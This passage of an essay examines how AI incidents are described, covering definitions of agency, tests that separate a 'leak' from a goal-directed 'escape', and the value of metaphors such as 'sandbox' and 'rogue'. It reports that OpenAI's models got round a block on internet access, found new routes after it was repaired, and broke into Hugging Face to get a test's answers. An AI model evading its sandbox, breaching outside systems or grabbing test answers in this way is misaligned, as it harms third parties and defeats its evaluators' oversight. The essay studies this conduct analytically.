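However, a device that ignores the goal is a weak alternative to the agent. Another device might use a lookup table with one entry for each of the four paths, such as "if the goal is on path 1, take path 1". If it makes mistakes as often as the agent, the lookup-table description predicts the ten successes equally well. The evidence then favours neither description, even if the experimenter keeps moving the goal among the same four paths.

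The observer has to decide between them using prior assumptions. There are 4^4, or 256, possible tables, and only one has all four entries right. An observer who considers every table equally likely, and has seen every path reach the goal, will still favour the agent by roughly 250 to 1. An observer who knows that an engineer wrote the correct table has no reason to favour the agent. Size also matters, because a table for a thousand situations needs a thousand correct entries, while "go to the goal" stays the same length. The people who told Casey Newton that AI models were only repeating hacker stories were in effect proposing a very large table.

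The experiments by Orseau and colleagues depended on assumptions in the same way. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted this better if agents could have only one goal, but the agent description fitted far better once the researchers allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Their method can therefore show that describing a system as having goals is useful to somebody, but it can't establish what the system really is.

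### Would it act differently?

Another approach is to change a system's surroundings instead of only observing its behavior. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Under the new definition, the rock is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

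Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only three times in four, and slips into the opposite one the rest of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had enough attempts to learn about the ice, will then start to head left, away from where the cheese usually is. A mouse that follows the rule "head for the usual square" will keep heading right.

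The same kind of change would distinguish the lookup table at the four paths from a system that could learn and was pursuing the goal. If the experimenter secretly rerouted the paths so that path 1 led to where path 2 used to end, the table would keep giving the old answers, while the other system would change its choices.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by trial and reward is generally not an agent if it can no longer learn, but the training process that produced it is. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that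 creates them.

Critics of the word "rogue" should welcome this conclusion, because here an exact account of agency leads back to the people who made the system. An AI model may still have goal-directed behaviour of its own. Even if its weights are fixed, the harness feeds the result of each action back to it as text, so it may change course within a single run, though whether it does so needs to be tested.

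The definition also does not fully settle where an agent begins and ends. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program in which one component selects actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. They show that researchers can accurately describe this program as two agents or, in less detail, as one. People who argue about whether "the agent" is the model alone or the model plus its harness may similarly be describing the same system at different levels of detail.

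Passing this test doesn't show that a system feels anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition and uses the term "functional agency", which it distinguishes from agency that involves experience.

### Close the opening and try again

These definitions suggest a way to tell a leak from an escape. Investigators can close the known opening, run the system again, and see whether the behaviour stops or continues by another route. If the shop's problem was only a leak, the requests will fail once the download server stops forwarding them, and the pricing test will end with an error message. If the behaviour was goal-directed, the agent may look for the price list elsewhere.

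Finding another route is not enough evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, because water also comes out of a second crack when somebody seals the first. Investigators should also move the goal. They could put the price list back in the shop's own folder to see whether the search stops, or move it to a different machine to see whether the attempts follow it. Water would keep flowing the same way wherever the list was.

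If the behaviour stops, that is weak evidence against a goal, since the agent may have run out of time or approaches to try. Investigators therefore need many runs of each version, in an environment where any further opening leads only to a dummy. But a model may behave differently if it can distinguish the dummies from the real internet.

OpenAI's staff carried out something like this test by accident. They rebuilt the overloaded server after 4 July, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet. This fits goal-directed behaviour better than a leak, but it was not a controlled experiment. Many agents were running at once, and nobody gave some of them the test answers to see whether those agents would stop looking. Anthropic's reruns of its incidents were better controlled because its researchers deliberately altered the evidence, but they were studying what made the models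 stop, not whether the models would find another way out.

The result affects how engineers should fix the problem. Closing the opening may be enough to stop a leak, but if the behaviour is goal-directed, they should expect the system to look for other openings, and should also change the task, the instructions or the training.

### What has no exact version

Neither a count of bits nor a test of adaptation can measure blame. A whistleblower's memo and a stolen password may contain the same number of bits. The mouse that changes direction on the ice and a burglar who tries the back door because the front door is locked both adapt, but only the burglar has done something wrong. He is to blame because of what he could understand and what he owed to other people, and the definitions include neither.

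"Revolt" can be partly translated into a technical claim. When a model breaks a rule to finish its assigned task, researchers can change the setup so that breaking the rule no longer helps, and see whether the model still breaks it. If it does, the task is a poor explanation for the behaviour. But revolt also means recognising an authority and rejecting it. A model that keeps breaking the rule might be doing that, or it might have picked up a bad habit in training.

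Freedom is the hardest part of "escape" to translate into technical terms. People usually assume that a prisoner is better off outside, as Vernor Vinge did in his thought experiment. Noninterference concerns effects on others and the mouse test concerns adaptation, so neither shows whether a sandbox is bad for the process inside it. A process that gains access to another machine can do more than before, but it still depends on whoever controls the power supply.

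### The case for mechanical wording

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs hopeful names, a habit he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, because the programmer still has to show that it understands anything. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could then be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the passage as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted it. According to Dr. Dobb's, wishful naming was one of three mistakes by AI researchers that McDermott's paper concentrates on.

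McDermott's advice about words for minds applies equally well to words for containers. "Sandbox" and "isolated" are hopeful names too. If OpenAI had called its test environment "R17", a newcomer would have had to ask which connections it blocked and how anybody knew, but the name "sandbox" makes those questions seem unnecessary.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argues for care with mental words. He observes that it is harmless to say a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, because nobody then tries to instruct the watch. The distinction between using a figure of speech and treating something as a person is less clear with language models, since adding an instruction to "think step by step" can improve their answers. People who see such instructions succeed may easily start to treat the model as a person in other respects.

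Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. The bare model calculates which words are likely to come next. It may encode that "Burundi" often follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Someone can likewise know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", although the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien, who also writes as Halvar Flake, takes a harder line. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), he is baffled that intelligent people attribute "almost magical human-like powers" to what he regards as matrix multiplication with a few other operations in between. He compares asking whether such a system will "wake up" to asking a meteorologist whether a weather calculation will. He would rather talk about undesirable sequences of words than about misaligned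 values.

This wording focuses on something engineers can observe, but it does not remove the difficulty. The same command may be a routine backup on one computer and a theft on another, so nobody can decide which sequences are undesirable without knowing what they do. The fact that a model consists of multiplications is not an argument against its having goals either. As somebody reminded Dullien, a brain is just proteins and currents. A more useful difference between the weather calculation and an AI agent is that the calculation has no tools, so it won't look for another internet connection if someone blocks the one it has.

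Describing models in human terms may also narrow what researchers think of trying. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) analyses hundreds of thousands of articles and finds that such terms are becoming more common. The paper accepts that they are often useful, but argues that they carry assumptions, such as that a model has to reason in natural language because people seem to. The word "agent" may also carry assumptions outside research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that once people think of a model as an agent or a companion, they easily come to expect of it everything they expect of other people.

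### The case for keeping some metaphors

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1979 that scientists cannot always do without metaphors. Some metaphors only help with teaching, such as the comparison of an atom to a tiny solar system, since physicists can also describe the atom without it. Others form part of a theory, because for a time scientists have no other way to state what they mean. Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who described thinking as a kind of computing. They did not yet know how far the comparison held, and finding out was part of their research.

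"Leak" and "goal" have arguably both led to technical measures. Smith derives the standard definition of leaked information by rearranging an equation that treats information like a liquid, then shows where that definition is misleading. Kenton and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons and end with an experiment on a mouse. Nobody seems to have derived a comparable measure from "rogue". David Krueger uses the word for systems that disobey instructions and resist shutdown, but researchers can count instances of both behaviors without using the term.

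A metaphor can also suggest a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks human learning is a better comparison for modern AI than statistics is. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, he writes that this comparison suggests models, like children, should benefit greatly from a curriculum that goes from easy material to hard, but he has yet to see a convincing demonstration of this. Barak still uses metaphors when he teaches, but he distrusts any article that claims "AI is like X" and prefers "This aspect of AI is like X."

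Barak also translates one of the metaphors into technical terms. He recasts the genie who grants wishes too literally as "over-optimising", the familiar problem of a program that does well on the measure its designers chose but badly on what they cared about. He says engineers have standard remedies for this and doubts that it will prove insurmountable. The translation is helpful, but it may make the problem look easier than it is. The standard remedies need a second measure to check against, and the staff of the UK AI Security Institute had none for "leave real people alone", a limit they had not written down.

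The strongest practical argument for talk of goals is that it predicts behaviour better than the available alternatives. Someone who thought "they want the answers, and Hugging Face may have them" could have guessed that OpenAI's models would attack Hugging Face, although that is easier to say in hindsight. Nobody could have worked this out by reading the models' weights. The same reasoning also counts against some descriptions of the models' goals. If they had wanted freedom, we might have expected them to copy their weights to another computer, but OpenAI did not report that they did.

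In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke agrees with Dullien that models predict sequences of words, but disagrees that people should therefore give up human terms. Shanahan urges care with such terms but still allows them. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend moving freely between several metaphors instead of using only one.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the interpretation of his earlier paper in which a model is "just" a predictor of words. He thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to look things up, run programs and act on what they find. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. The agents of 2026 couldn't do that either, but they could check whether a password worked. Shanahan also admits that describing models mechanically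 is clumsy. It is easier to say that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a certain paper than that its weights predispose it to produce one string of characters when given another.

### One incident in three sentences

A headline might read "OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face." The table gives three accurate ways to rewrite it without "escaped", but each leaves out something important.

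| Emphasis | Sentence | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | "Requests from an OpenAI test passed through a server meant for installing software and reached Hugging Face." | Engineers can check it against the logs. It identifies the opening. | Why the requests went to Hugging Face. That they broke into its systems. Who decided how to run the test. |
| Goal | "OpenAI's models got round a block on internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test." | It explains the choice of target. It warns that closing one opening may not be enough. | The decisions of OpenAI's staff. Some readers will also take it as a judgement of the models' character. |
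| People | "OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with safeguards off and without its usual monitors, and they broke into Hugging Face." | It names the organisation that can change the arrangements and answer for them. | That OpenAI had tried to block internet access. How the models got past the block, and what they were looking for. |

A reporter with room for two sentences can combine them: "OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with safeguards off and without its usual monitors. The models exploited a flaw to get around a block on internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers." This still attributes a purpose to the models, but investigators could test for that purpose by moving the answers.

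A headline writer doesn't have that much room. "OpenAI hacking test breaches Hugging Face" is six words long, names the company and suggests neither a prisoner nor a rebel, but it doesn't make clear that OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as the target.
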